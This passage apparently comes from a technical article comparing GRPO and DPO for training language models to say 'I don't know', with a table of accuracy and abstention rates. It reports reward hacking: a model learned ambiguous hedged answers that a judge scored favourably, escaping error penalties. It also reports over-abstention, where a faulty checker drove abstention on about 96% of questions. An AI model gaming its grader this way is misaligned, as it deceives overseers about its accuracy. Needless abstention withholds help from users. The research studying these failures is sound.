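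They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same Llama model with documents. In the DPO pairs, "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer for unknown questions, and a right answer was preferred to a wrong one for the others. For iterative DPO, they rebuilt the pairs from the newly trained model before each round. The figures are averages over the four test sets, and those for right answers and abstentions are derived from the published scores.

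| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| GRPO, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Refreshing the preference pairs helped for three rounds, then stopped helping. Wei and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead to its constant supply of new responses. But the comparison put DPO at a disadvantage. A question counted as known if even one answer in 256 was right, so few pairs can have favoured abstaining, and DPO's loss had no SFT term to keep the refusal sentence likely.

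DPO can make a refusal more likely without the model ever producing it. GRPO avoids this because it rewards only responses that the model has just written. This also means GRPO can't teach a response the model never tries, as Granite's maths results show.

### Failures that remain

Errors in checking answers during training do at least as much harm as errors in fixed preference pairs. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. Such checkers tend to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. When the right answers in a group are all marked wrong, abstentions score highest, so the model learns to abstain even on questions it can answer.

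A builder who doesn't write any preference pairs still chooses the training questions, and that choice determines how often abstaining wins. Gao and colleagues trained Llama with KARL on questions it could already answer about 90% of the time. Nearly every group contained a right answer, so abstaining almost never won. On the ordinary test questions, the trained model abstained 0.5% of the time and was wrong 51.0% of the time. Training on questions it got right only about 10% of the time worked almost as well as the normal mix.

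A three-level reward also has no separate score for a hedged answer. When Gao and colleagues used a judge model to sort responses into right, wrong and abstaining, the trained model learned to write ambiguous responses. The judge could count these as right if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't, so they escaped the penalty for errors. The researchers therefore first search for phrases such as "I don't know" and count any response that contains one as an abstention. This closes the loophole, but it treats a useful answer with an honest caveat as no answer.

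Other rewards also score the model's stated confidence. Wei and colleagues describe one, RLCR, in which the model states a confidence with every answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. But it always answers, so someone still has to decide below what confidence "I don't know" would serve the user better.
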